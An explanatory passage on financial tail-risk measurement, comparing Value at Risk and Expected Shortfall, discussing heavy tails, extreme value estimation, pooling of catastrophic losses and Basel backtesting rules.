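A bank whose losses followed a bell curve would thus need about the same capital as before, and one with heavier tails would need more. But the lower level gives rare losses less weight. The insurance seller's ES falls from 80 at 99% to 32 at 97.5%, because the disaster now makes up less than a third of the tail. Capital of 32 is still better than the 0 implied by VaR, though it would cover only about a third of a claim.

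Regulators still use VaR. Wang's *Robustness issues on risk measures* lists the Basel rules as using both measures, the European Union's Solvency II as using VaR, and the Swiss Solvency Test for insurers as using ES. The choice of measure matters to an insurer with a 0.4% chance of losing 100 in a year, because its 99.5% VaR is 0 while its 99% ES is 40. ES forecasts are harder to check against later losses than VaR forecasts.

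### How much ES adds in a heavy tail

If losses follow a power law with tail index a, then VaR_u is proportional to (1 − u)^(−1/a). Averaging this over all levels above α gives

ES_α = a/(a − 1) × VaR_α

The multiple depends only on the tail index. Together with the change in confidence level, it determines how much more capital the Basel switch would require for a power-law tail.

| Tail index | ES divided by VaR at the same level | 97.5% ES divided by 99% VaR |
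|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.26 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.63 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 4.78 |
| 1 or below | infinite | infinite |

Actual losses follow a power law only approximately and only far into the tail. The Student-t with three degrees of freedom, for example, has a ratio of Expected Shortfall to Value at Risk of 1.54 at 99%. For a normal distribution, the ratio is 1.15 at 99% and falls towards 1 at higher levels. An analyst with good estimates of both measures can therefore compare them to learn about the shape of the tail.

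For moderately heavy tails, with an index of 3 or 4, ES adds less than its reputation might suggest, because a supervisor could get the same capital by multiplying VaR by a constant. The advantage of ES is that the multiple adjusts to the portfolio. A fixed multiple would still require no capital from the insurance seller, whose VaR is 0.

When the tail index is 1 or below, ES is infinite at every confidence level, although VaR remains finite. A firm could still calculate a finite ES from its records, but the estimate would tend to grow as data accumulated. Non-life insurance losses have a tail index close to 1 when treaties do not cap the payout.

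Even a finite ES is hard to bound from data alone. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (Pariente and Indelman, 2025) gives an upper limit that holds for a loss distribution of any shape, provided the observations are independent and the analyst knows the largest possible loss. With fewer than about 15,000 observations, or sixty years of daily trading data, the 95%-confidence limit for the 99% ES equals that largest possible loss. The bound is conservative, but any guarantee of this kind must give some weight to the largest possible loss, because no finite sample can rule out a small chance of it.

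### What the average can hide

The 99% ES is 80 for a 1% chance of losing 80, a 0.8% chance of losing 100 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing 800,000. A firm with 80 in capital can pay in full in the first case. In the second it leaves its customers 20 short, and in the third it pays them a ten-thousandth of what it owes. The three have the same ES because ES weights each loss in the tail only by its probability. Someone who could recover from a loss of 100 but not from one of 800,000 would not consider them equally bad.

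Koch-Medina and Munari (2016), in *Unexpected shortfalls of Expected Shortfall*, show that ES can give a misleading picture of the tail, and that capital rules based on ES do not necessarily protect a firm's creditors much better than rules based on VaR. Firms may also be able to exploit ES-based rules to reduce their capital.

A bet that loses 100 with probability 0.5% and gains 100 otherwise shows one source of trouble. The worst 1% of its outcomes is half losses and half gains, so its 99% ES is 0. Because ES is positively homogeneous, a bet 10,000 times as large also has an ES of 0. A firm could make the larger bet without any capital. Its creditors would then bear a loss of 1,000,000 in one period out of 200, and its owners would keep the gains from the other 199.

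VaR does no better here, since the 99% VaR of the smaller bet is −100. Koch-Medina and Munari conclude that supervisors and firms should use ES cautiously, not that it lacks merit as a risk measure. They mainly object to treating a capital requirement based on ES as a promise that creditors will be paid.

### The robustness dispute

Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, raised a different objection, that a single extreme loss can substantially change the ES estimate. They took 1,000 loss scenarios for a derivatives portfolio, supplied by Société Générale, which gave a 99% VaR of $8.887 million and a 99% ES of $9.291 million. They then added one more scenario and varied its size. The VaR barely moved, however large the new loss was, but the ES kept rising with it. A loss of $20 million raised the ES by about 12%.

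They called an estimate robust if small changes in the loss distribution change it only slightly, and proved that robustness conflicts with subadditivity for risk measures that are weighted averages of quantiles. Such a measure is subadditive only if it gives larger losses at least as much weight as smaller ones, so it must give some weight to the most extreme losses. VaR is robust because it puts all its weight on one quantile and none on larger losses.

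The size of the effect depends on how ES is estimated. Cont and colleagues found that ES calculated directly from the scenarios reacted far more strongly to an additional large loss than ES calculated from a fitted normal distribution. A bank could therefore make its ES steadier by assuming a normal distribution, but this would reintroduce the thin-tail assumption that ES was meant to avoid.

Krätschmer and colleagues replied that this notion of robustness, which came from classical statistics, is unsuitable for measuring risk. It treats two distributions as close if they differ only by a small amount of probability, even when their tails are completely different. A firm that never loses anything is therefore close to one with a 0.8% chance of losing 1,000,000, and a robust measure must assign them almost the same risk. *Law-invariant risk measures* (2014) also points out that robustness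 in this sense would essentially prevent a measure from distinguishing between different tails.

Even the ordinary average fails the test. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) shows that mixing in a loss of size κ with a small probability ε adds about ε × κ to the average, which grows without limit as κ increases. For the 99% ES, the effect is about 100 times larger. Krätschmer and colleagues therefore proposed measuring degrees of robustness with an index that runs from zero, for a measure fully sensitive to the tail, to infinity, for one that is robust in the classical sense.

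This reply is more convincing as a defence of the measure than of the estimates. A statistician who finds a height of 17 metres in a survey can assume a typing error, but a very large trading loss is often real and is the kind of event the bank wants to know about. However, Krätschmer and colleagues accept that stable estimates are desirable when a bank uses them to allocate capital, because changing the allocation can be costly.

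Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, reversed the objection by considering portfolios chosen to minimise the risk measure. In many simple problems of this kind, they found that minimising VaR generally leads to solutions that are not robust, while minimising ES generally leads to robust ones. For the insurance seller, raising the probability of disaster from 0.99% to 1.01% moves the 99% VaR from 0 to 100, but the ES only from 99 to 100. A trader who is minimising VaR therefore has a reason to look for positions just below the threshold, where a tiny error in the probability matters most.

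The amount of data also matters. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) notes that researchers introduced ES because VaR was not sensitive enough to risk, and that ES can make better use of a large simulation. With 100,000 simulated outcomes, the 99% ES is an average of 1,000 losses, while the VaR depends on a few outcomes around the 99,000th. But a bank with only a year of actual trading results has to calculate its 97.5% ES from about six losses, so one unusually bad day can raise it considerably, and a year without one can make it far too low.

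## Estimating losses rarer than the data

A year has about 250 trading days, and on average only two or three of them bring a loss beyond the 99% level. About one year in twelve has none. A loss beyond the 99.9% VaR should occur roughly once in four years, so most one-year records do not contain one. Estimates of VaR and ES at such levels are usually too low, for several separate reasons, most of which can occasionally make an estimate too high instead.

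### Too few losses in the record

Historical simulation cannot estimate a loss larger than the worst that past price changes would cause in today's portfolio. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, gives the example of someone who builds levees to the height of the worst flood on record. That flood must have been higher than every flood before it, so anyone who used the same method earlier would have built too low. If days are independent and market conditions stay the same, the worst loss of the next 250 days has an even chance of exceeding the worst loss of the last 250.

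ES has the same limit. Suppose losses follow a power law with a tail index of 2 and a 99% VaR of 10, which makes the 99% ES 20. A loss above 20 occurs on one day in 400 on average, and 53% of 250-day records contain no such loss. In those records, every loss is smaller than the true ES, so no average of them can reach it.

A short record can also make the estimate too high. If a disaster with a true daily probability of one in a thousand happens to fall within the year's 250 days, historical simulation assigns it a probability of one in 250, four times the true value.

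*Any Regulation of Risk Increases Risk* (2010) points out that even when returns follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of a small sample is below the true one slightly more than half the time. With five years of monthly returns, roughly one security in a hundred will have a sample standard deviation less than 80% of its true value.

A record without any failures does at least limit how likely a failure can be. If each trial has the same probability p of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

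(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this result the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the insurance seller has gone 100 periods without a claim, the probability of disaster could still be as high as about 3%. At 3%, the average loss would be 3 per period, or three times the premium. It takes about 300 claim-free periods to bring the bound below 1%, and about three million to bring it below one in a million.

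The rule gives a deliberately pessimistic bound, so the true probability will usually be lower (for the insurance seller it is 0.8%). Using the observed frequency instead would give an estimate of zero, which is too low for any disaster that can happen. The rule doesn't estimate the size of a loss, so after 300 periods without a claim, the supervisor still doesn't know whether a claim would cost 100 or 1,000,000.

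### A bell curve where the tail is heavy

A bank can estimate losses larger than any in its records by fitting a curve to the recorded losses, but the estimate then depends on the curve's shape. In August 2007 Goldman Sachs disclosed that GEO, one of its best-known hedge funds, was down 27% so far that year. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, said the bank had been seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

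One commentator estimated that such a move would occur once in 100,000 years. In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how often it would really occur if losses followed a normal distribution. The middle column below shows their figures. The right-hand column shows the corresponding odds for a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom (a tail index of 3), scaled to have the same standard deviation.

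| Loss of at least | Normal distribution | Student-t, tail index 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | one day in 44 | one day in 49 |
| 3 | once in 3 years | one day in 144 |
| 5 | once in 14,000 years | once in 2.5 years |
| 7 | once in 3.1 billion years | once in 7 years |
| 10 | once in 5 × 10²⁰ years | once in 19 years |
| 25 | once in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years | once in 295 years |

Under the normal distribution, even an eight-standard-deviation loss should occur less than once in the history of the universe. Dowd and colleagues asked whether money managers who suffer such losses are extremely unlucky or incompetent.

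They also dismissed the defence that real losses have heavier tails, arguing that moving the decimal point by a hundred places makes no practical difference to a number that small. But the difference does matter, because with a tail index of 3 a long-lived bank might see one such day. Heavy tails alone do not explain several in a row, since two in succession would still occur only about once in 20 million years if days were independent. The more likely explanation is that Goldman's standard deviation came from a calmer period and was far too small for that August.

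A normal distribution can overestimate the moderate quantiles of a heavy-tailed distribution while underestimating the extreme ones. At 95% it puts VaR at 1.64 standard deviations, when the correct figure for the Student-t is 1.36. By 99% the normal VaR is already too low, at 2.33 instead of 2.62, and at 99.9% it is only about half the true figure. A bank could therefore find that its model is, if anything, too cautious on ordinary bad days, and wrongly conclude that it is also reliable for rare ones.

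### Extrapolating beyond the worst loss

Extreme value theory replaces the guess about the whole curve with a theorem about its tail. The usual method is called peaks over threshold. The analyst picks a high threshold u, keeps only the losses above it, and records by how much each one exceeds u. For essentially all common distributions, these excesses approach a single family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution, as the threshold rises:

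P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how large the excesses typically are, and the shape ξ describes how heavy the tail is. When ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with a tail index of 1/ξ. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), which is a thin tail. When ξ is negative, there is a largest possible loss.

To find VaR, the analyst multiplies this probability by the share of observations above the threshold, sets the product equal to 1 − α and solves for the loss. If N of n observations are above u, the results are

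VaR_α = u + (σ/ξ) × [ ( (N/n) / (1 − α) )^ξ − 1 ]

ES_α = (VaR_α + σ − ξu) / (1 − ξ)

as *Bayesian analysis of extreme values in economic indexes and climate data* (2019) sets them out. When ξ is 0, VaR becomes u + σ × ln((N/n)/(1 − α)), and ES is VaR plus σ. When ξ is 1 or more, ES is infinite.

Suppose a portfolio lost more than 2% of its value on 50 of the last 1,000 days, and the fitted scale is 1%. At the 99.9% level, the ratio inside the formula is 5% divided by 0.1%, or 50. With a shape of 0.5, the VaR is 2 + 2 × (√50 − 1), or 14.1%, and the ES is twice that.

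| Shape ξ | Tail index | 99% VaR | 99% ES | 99.9% VaR | 99.9% ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (thin tail) | 3.6% | 4.6% | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 4.1% | 6.4% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.5% | 8.9% | 14.1% | 28.3% |

The shape hardly affects the 99% VaR, which lies within the range of the data, but it matters a great deal further into the tail, where the 99.9% ES is four times as large in the bottom row as in the top row. Fifty losses are too few to tell the rows apart. By the usual large-sample formula, an estimated shape of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.18, so a 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below 0 to about 0.66.

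Overestimating the shape parameter distorts ES more than underestimating it by the same amount. If the shape parameter is 0.3, raising it by 0.2 adds 14 percentage points to the 99.9% ES, while lowering it by 0.2 subtracts less than 6. A single unusually large loss in the record can therefore make the estimated ES much too high.

The analyst also has to choose the threshold. A low threshold keeps more data but includes ordinary losses that the theorem does not cover, which can bias the fit. Raising it reduces the bias but leaves fewer losses to fit. With a shape of 0.3, going from 2% to 3% would leave only about 20 of the 50 days. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) describes a common way to choose. The analyst estimates the tail index from the largest 10 losses, the largest 20 and so on, plots the estimates and looks for a flat stretch, often in the top 1% to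 5% of the data. The plot for the costs of fighting wildfires in Alberta has such a stretch, but the plot for returns on AT&T shares does not.

Troop, Godin and Yu (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, estimated the bias and subtracted it. In simulations, their ES estimates were more accurate than those of competing methods, and they could use a much lower threshold without adding much bias. Their method requires a shape parameter below 1, because otherwise ES is infinite.

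All these methods assume that unseen losses belong to the same tail as recorded losses. If the insurance seller also covered broken windows, thousands of small claims would give an excellent fit for broken windows but no information about hurricanes. Extrapolation for language models has the same weakness. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the extrapolated estimate can be far too low when the tests lack a rare kind of input. Peaks over threshold is still a clear improvement on stopping at the worst recorded loss, if the analyst reports the range of tail shapes the data allow as well as the best fit.

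### Why averages usually come out too low

The average loss in a record is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, but in a typical record it can still be too low. The insurance seller's expected loss is 0.8 per period. After 50 periods, the seller has a 67% chance of having paid no claims, which gives an average loss of 0. If it has paid any claims, the average is at least 2, which is much too high.

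When losses have heavy tails, the sample average can be too low more often than not, even in very large samples. *The lower tail problem for homogeneous functionals of stable processes* gives the relevant probability for the stable distributions, which describe the error in the average of many such losses. When the tail index a is between 1 and 2, and only losses (not gains) have the heavy tail, the sample average exceeds the true mean with probability 1 − 1/a. At an index of 1.2, the average is too low in about five samples in six. In the sixth, one or more enormous losses push it too high.

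More data improves these estimates only slowly. Taleb calculated how many observations from a one-sided stable distribution it takes for the average to be as precise as the average of 30 observations from a normal distribution.

| Tail index | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | 30 |
| 1.75 | 79 |
| 1.5 | 737 |
| 1.25 | 1.9 million |
| 1.125 | about 2 × 10¹⁴ |

The last row is close to the "80/20" rule, under which a fifth of the people own four fifths of the land. A finite standard deviation does not remove the problem. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) gives the number of observations equivalent to 30 from a normal distribution as 120 for a Student-t distribution with a tail index of 3, and 543 for a one-sided power law with the same index. ES has the same problem because it is an average of tail losses, and only a small part of the record counts towards it.

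Taleb recommends estimating the tail index, a, first and calculating the average loss from it. For a pure power law, the average is a/(a − 1) times the smallest possible loss, and the analyst can estimate a from all the observations, even if the largest losses have not yet occurred. This is usually better than averaging the losses directly, but the result is sensitive to small errors in a when a is near 1. The average is 6 times the minimum when a is 1.2 and 11 times when a is 1.1.

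*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) takes a similar approach to wars. Cirillo and Taleb collected 565 conflicts from the last two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 casualties, and scaled the casualties to today's world population. They fitted the tail by peaks over threshold and found a shape parameter of about 1.6, which would make the average infinite. But no war can kill more than the world's population, which was then 7.2 billion. They therefore transformed the casualty figures so that this maximum became infinite while the figures for most wars hardly changed. They fitted the tail to the transformed figures and converted the result back to get a finite average.

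For wars with more than 145,000 casualties, the recorded average was 17.7 million and the estimated true average was 36.9 million, about twice as high. With other thresholds, the ratio ranged from 1.85 to 2.88. Raising the assumed maximum casualties for a single war to 9 billion raised the estimate only to 40.4 million. The estimate depends much more on the assumption that the same power law continues far beyond the data. No war on the list killed more than 19% of the world's population, and a substantial part of the estimated average comes from wars worse than that. If something limits wars well before they reach everyone alive, the estimate is too high.

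### When pooling makes things worse

A loss distribution with a tail index below 1 has no finite average unless losses have an upper limit. Researchers have found tail indices below 1 for a number of catastrophes, and Chen and Wang list many of these findings.

| Kind of loss | Estimated tail index |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Wildfire suppression in Alberta | about 0.85 |
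| Earthquakes | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| Banks' operational losses, by business line | 0.7 to 1.2 |

Some of these estimates are quite uncertain. Six of the eight business lines in the last row had an index below 1, but only two were significantly below it. The amount of money in the world is also finite, so no financial loss can really have an infinite average. Chen and Wang reply that models with an infinite average often fit the data better than models with a finite one. An analyst can cut off the tail at some maximum, but the average then depends heavily on that maximum. With a tail index of 0.5, raising the maximum a hundredfold raises the average about tenfold.

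Insurance depends on pooling, but for independent losses with a tail index below 1, pooling raises VaR at high enough confidence levels. Suppose two firms each face an independent loss with a tail index of 0.5 and a minimum of 1, and agree to pay half of both losses. Pooling raises each firm's chance of losing more than 100 from 10% to 14.1%.

Earlier results of this kind mostly concerned the far tail. In *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) proved that pooling independent power-law losses with the same index of 1 or below raises the chance of exceeding any threshold above the smallest possible loss. The pool therefore has a higher VaR at every confidence level, however many firms join and however they divide the shares. A firm in the pool pays less when its own disaster happens, but it also pays towards everyone else's, and the second effect is stronger.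 The paper also extends the result to losses that occur only after a rare trigger such as an earthquake.

When the average loss is finite, pooling cannot make a firm more likely to exceed every threshold, because that would raise the firm's average loss, which pooling leaves unchanged. The firm that took half of each insurance contract, for example, was more likely to lose at least 50 but much less likely to lose 100. Vincent (2025), in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, showed that pooling always raises the chance of exceeding thresholds close to zero, and gave conditions under which it does so for all thresholds, including for losses that differ from one another. When the average is finite, pooled losses vary less around it, so any risk-averse person would still choose to pool.

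A cap on payouts makes the average loss finite. However, when two firms share losses equally, the cap does not change the chance that each firm's share exceeds any threshold below half the cap, so only the largest losses become less likely. An insurer that assumes pooling always makes it safer could therefore hold too little capital, while one that applies the infinite-mean result to capped contracts would overstate the danger from the largest losses.

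### Calm periods and crises

The calculations so far assume that the past is a fair sample of the future, but markets alternate between calm and turbulence. Suppose daily returns are normal, with a standard deviation of 1% in calm periods and 3% in turbulent ones. A bank with a year of calm data calculates a 99% VaR of 2.3%. When turbulence begins, losses exceed that figure on more than one day in five. Once turbulent days fill the record, the VaR rises to 7%. If calm then returns, the estimate is three times too high until those days drop out of the record.

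Losing days also come in runs. *Critical Market Crashes* examined unbroken runs of losses and gains in the shares of 29 companies, most of them among the largest in the United States. The most extreme runs were about ten times as common as a fitted curve implied. A bank that extends its one-day VaR to two weeks by assuming that each day's return is independent of the others will underestimate the risk of such runs.

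More basically, a calm record is weak evidence of safety because no number of quiet days can rule out a heavy tail, whereas one sufficiently large loss can rule out a thin one. Taleb's example is Argentina's stock market, whose returns gave little sign of how heavy their tail was until a single day's fall on August 12, 2019. In Cirillo and Taleb's war data, conflicts with at least 5 million casualties were on average 93 years apart. If they occur at random at that rate, any given 60-year period has a 52% chance of containing none, so going that long without one would be little evidence that such wars had become rarer.

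The insurance seller looks safest just before its first disaster, because until then it has collected the same premium every period. The Sharpe ratio, a common measure of investment performance, is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns, so the firm's ratio would be extremely high. Taleb reproduces a chart by Raphael Douady that compares hedge funds' Sharpe ratios before the 2008 crisis with their losses during it. A high ratio did not predict smaller losses and, if anything, weakly predicted failure.

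Correlations also rise in a crisis, because investors who need cash sell whatever they can, and prices that usually move separately fall together. If a bank has 100 positions with normal returns, each with a standard deviation of $1 million, and every pair has a correlation of 0.1, its 99% VaR is about $77 million. If the correlation rises to 0.6, the VaR rises to about $181 million, even though no single position has become riskier.

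A higher correlation can mean less risk. If a bank has bet on one price rising and another falling, its gains on one bet offset its losses on the other as long as the two prices move together. The danger is that they stop moving together, and an estimate that used too low a correlation would overstate the bank's risk.

A record without disasters contains no information about whether disasters would coincide, because it would be the same either way. If the insurance seller's two contracts are independent, the chance of paying both in the same period is 0.0064%. If they cover neighbouring towns and the same hurricane would destroy both towns, the chance is 0.8%, 125 times as high, and the 99% ES rises from 100.64 to 160.

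### When the calculation itself is wrong

A risk estimate can also be wrong because of a mistake in the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this possibility matters most for disasters that experts consider extremely unlikely. An expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe X is really giving its probability on the assumption that the argument, A, is sound. The probability that people care about has a second term:

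P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the reader could conclude that the argument was almost certainly flawed.

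A one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed is a fairly generous assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide the possible errors into errors of theory, model and calculation. For instance, the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 megatons.

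Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. In 1999 physicists calculated that an American collider, the RHIC, had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of creating a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. The argument had around 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, there was a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in one part of the argument. It had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to make the calculation if the Earth had not survived. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected bound was below one in a trillion per year, so finding a flaw doesn't necessarily raise the estimate.

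The method's weak point is P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails. If the reader had put this at one in ten million instead of one in a thousand, the total would have been 1.1 in a billion, hardly different from the report's figure. Ord and colleagues admit that few people would claim to know what value to use for the Large Hadron Collider. Their formula is therefore more useful for showing that a tiny estimate is unreliable than for producing a better one. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the collider's safety analysis. He spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

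Several independent arguments for the same conclusion can support much more confidence than one, because all of them would have to fail. The Geneva analysis, for example, argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any that did not would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, cosmic rays would already have destroyed certain stars that astronomers can still see.

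Allowing for a possible flaw in an argument nearly always raises a very small probability estimate, because almost any alternative is larger. It usually lowers a very high estimate, such as a report's 99.99% probability of a disaster.

The same arithmetic applies to banks, especially since Danielsson considers it practically impossible to identify the distribution of financial returns accurately. Suppose a bank is 95% sure that its returns are normal, and thinks they otherwise follow a Student-t distribution with a tail index of 3. Allowing for this doubt raises the probability of a loss that is 1% likely under the normal distribution to 1.02%. For a loss of seven standard deviations, the same 5% doubt raises the estimated frequency from once in 3.1 billion years to about once in 130 years.

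## Checking tail forecasts against what happened

A bank can backtest its risk model by comparing past forecasts with the losses that followed. Each evening it records its VaR for the next day, then checks whether that day's loss exceeds the VaR, which is called an exception. If the 99% VaR is right, each day has a 1% chance of an exception, so a year of 250 trading days should contain 2.5 exceptions on average.

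The count varies from year to year. If days are independent, the probability of exactly x exceptions in n days is the binomial formula

P(x) = n! / (x! × (n − x)!) × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)

where p is 1%. A correct model has no exceptions in 8.1% of years, exactly two in 25.7%, and five or more in 10.8%. Three or four exceptions in a year are therefore no cause for alarm.

It is hard to decide which loss to compare with an evening VaR, because the VaR describes the positions the bank holds that evening and traders change them the next day. As the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) explains, trading during the day can cause exceptions even when the model is sound, and steady fee income can hide exceptions that a flawed model would otherwise produce. Positions change so much over ten days that the committee chose to test one-day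 forecasts, even though capital depended on a ten-day figure. Banks now count exceptions once using their actual results and once using the results that the previous evening's positions would have produced, and the higher count applies. Under the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, both sets of results exclude fees, and a day with a missing figure counts as an exception.

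### Tests for the number and timing of exceptions

In 1995 the economist Paul Kupiec proposed what is now the standard coverage test. It compares the probability of the observed count at the promised rate p with its probability at the observed rate x/n:

LR = 2 × [ x × ln( (x/n) / p ) + (n − x) × ln( (1 − x/n) / (1 − p) ) ]

LR is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. In large samples, a correct model gives an LR above 3.84 about 5% of the time, so an analyst who accepts that rate of false alarms rejects any model above 3.84. With 250 days and a 99% VaR, six exceptions give 3.56 and seven give 5.50, so the analyst rejects the model if there are seven or more. A year without exceptions gives 5.03, which also leads to rejection, because the VaR looks too high.

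One year is a small sample, however. A correct model has no exceptions or at least seven in 9.5% of years, so the rate of false alarms is nearly twice the intended 5%. The test also misses many bad models. A model whose VaR covers only 98% of days has twice as many exceptions as it should, but it still passes in about three years out of four.

Kupiec's test also does not account for when the exceptions happen. Five exceptions in a year give an LR of only 1.96, whether they are months apart or all in one week. A cluster is much more worrying, because a bank may be able to absorb one bad day but not five in a row. Clustering also suggests the model failed to adjust when markets became more dangerous.

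Peter Christoffersen published a test in 1998 for whether exceptions cluster. It compares how often an exception follows an ordinary day with how often one follows another exception. If the model is correct, both frequencies should be close to 1%. If the five exceptions fall on consecutive days, the second frequency is four in five, and the test statistic is about 31, far above the threshold of 3.84. If they are far apart, the statistic is about 0.2. Adding Christoffersen's statistic to Kupiec's gives a joint test of the number and timing of exceptions, with a threshold of 5.99.

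The test compares only neighbouring days, so a bank with an exception every second day for two weeks would pass it. Christoffersen and Denis Pelletier later developed a test that can detect such patterns by using the number of days between exceptions.

### Basel's three zones

The Basel Committee's backtest uses only the number of exceptions in the latest 250 days. This count determines the multiplier the bank applies to its modelled risk when calculating capital. The multiplier started at 3 under the 1996 rules, as a margin for error in the model, and starts at 1.5 under the newer ES rules.

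| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier, 1996 rules | Multiplier, ES rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Yellow (now amber) | 5 | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| | 6 | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| | 7 | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| | 8 | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| | 9 | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The increases are meant to return the model to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the VaR covers only 98% of days. For a normal distribution, the 99% quantile is about 1.14 times the 98% quantile, so a multiplier of 3 has to rise by about 14%, or roughly 0.40. Heavy tails would require a larger increase, which the committee took into account in choosing the increments. The US Federal Reserve was using the older scale when it raised JP Morgan's multiplier to 3.5. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty* attributes that increase to the bank's third successive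 cluster of exceptions.

In the yellow zone, a bank can avoid the increase by showing that its model is sound. It must explain each exception. The 1996 framework lists possible causes, from bad luck to an overseas office misreporting its positions or a computer dividing by 250 instead of 225. In the red zone the increase is automatic, though supervisors may waive it if one sudden change in markets caused all the exceptions. The committee wanted them to do this only in "the most extraordinary circumstances".

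The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities behind the zones.

| Days the VaR really covers | Expected exceptions | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.7% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

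A correct model leaves the green zone in about 11% of years, while a model with twice the permitted rate of exceptions stays in it about 44% of the time. Moving the boundary would reduce one kind of error but increase the other, so the committee did not set a single pass mark. It acknowledged the weakness in 1996 but preferred an imperfect rule to relying on supervisors' judgement alone.

Capital can differ a lot between models whose coverage differs only slightly. For a normal distribution, the 99% quantile is 2.33 standard deviations and the 97% quantile is 1.88, about a fifth lower. A bank whose 99% VaR is too low by that much would still cover 97% of days and have a one in eight chance of ending the year in the green zone.

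More data would help. Over 1,000 days, a correct model has 10 exceptions on average and a model with 98% coverage has 20. If a supervisor rejects models with 15 or more, only about 8% of correct models fail and about 10% of models with 98% coverage pass. But 1,000 days is four years of trading, and by then the bank has probably changed its model and its portfolio.

### How long a one-in-1,000 forecast takes to test

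A bank with a correct 99.9% daily VaR has a 78% chance of going a year without a loss beyond the forecast. If such losses were really five times as likely as the bank believed, the chance would still be 29%.

To expect 2.5 exceptions at the 99.9% level, a supervisor would need 2,500 trading days, or ten years. The test would then be only as reliable as Basel's one-year test at 99%. Matching the more reliable four-year test would take 40 years. By the rule of three, it would take about twelve years (3,000 days) without an exception to show with 95% confidence that the daily probability of one is no higher than one in 1,000.

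Tail forecasts are harder to check over longer horizons. Solvency II's 99.5% VaR covers a year, so one insurer would need 500 years of results to expect 2.5 exceptions. Pooling the results of many insurers would shorten the wait only if their losses were largely independent. The same arithmetic applies to forecasts of rare failures by AI models, although developers can run many more trials than a bank has trading days.

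### Elicitability

A supervisor or risk manager who wants to compare two models needs a scoring rule, a formula that assigns each forecast a penalty once the actual loss is known. A statistic is elicitable if, under some scoring rule, forecasting its true value gives the lowest average penalty. The mean is elicitable because it minimises the average squared error. VaR is elicitable too. If v is the forecast and L the loss, one suitable penalty is

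(1 − α) × v + max(L − v, 0)

This is Rockafellar and Uryasev's cost formula multiplied by 1 − α, so the true VaR gives the lowest average penalty.

In 2011 the statistician Tilmann Gneiting pointed out that ES is not elicitable, meaning that no scoring rule always gives the correct ES the lowest average penalty. A firm that is certain to lose 80 has a 99% ES of 80, and so does the insurance seller, which has a 0.8% chance of losing 100. Suppose a scoring rule made 80 the best forecast for both. If a fair coin decided which position a firm received, the average penalty for any forecast would be halfway between its penalties for the two positions, so 80 would still be the best forecast. But the firm would then have a 50% chance of losing 80 and a 0.4% chance of losing 100, which makes its ES 88.

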